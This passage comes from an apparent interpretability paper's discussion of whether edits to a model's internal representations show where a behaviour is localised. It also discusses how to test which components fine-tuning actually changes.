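Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, similarly ask how strongly an edit to a model's internal representations that produces the expected behaviour supports the claim that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. A more direct test of whether fine-tuning modifies particular components is to train all the weights and measure which ones change. *Beyond Static Interpretability* comes close to this by comparing its forecast with the 50 most important components of a fully fine-tuned model, but a component can become important without any change to its own weights.
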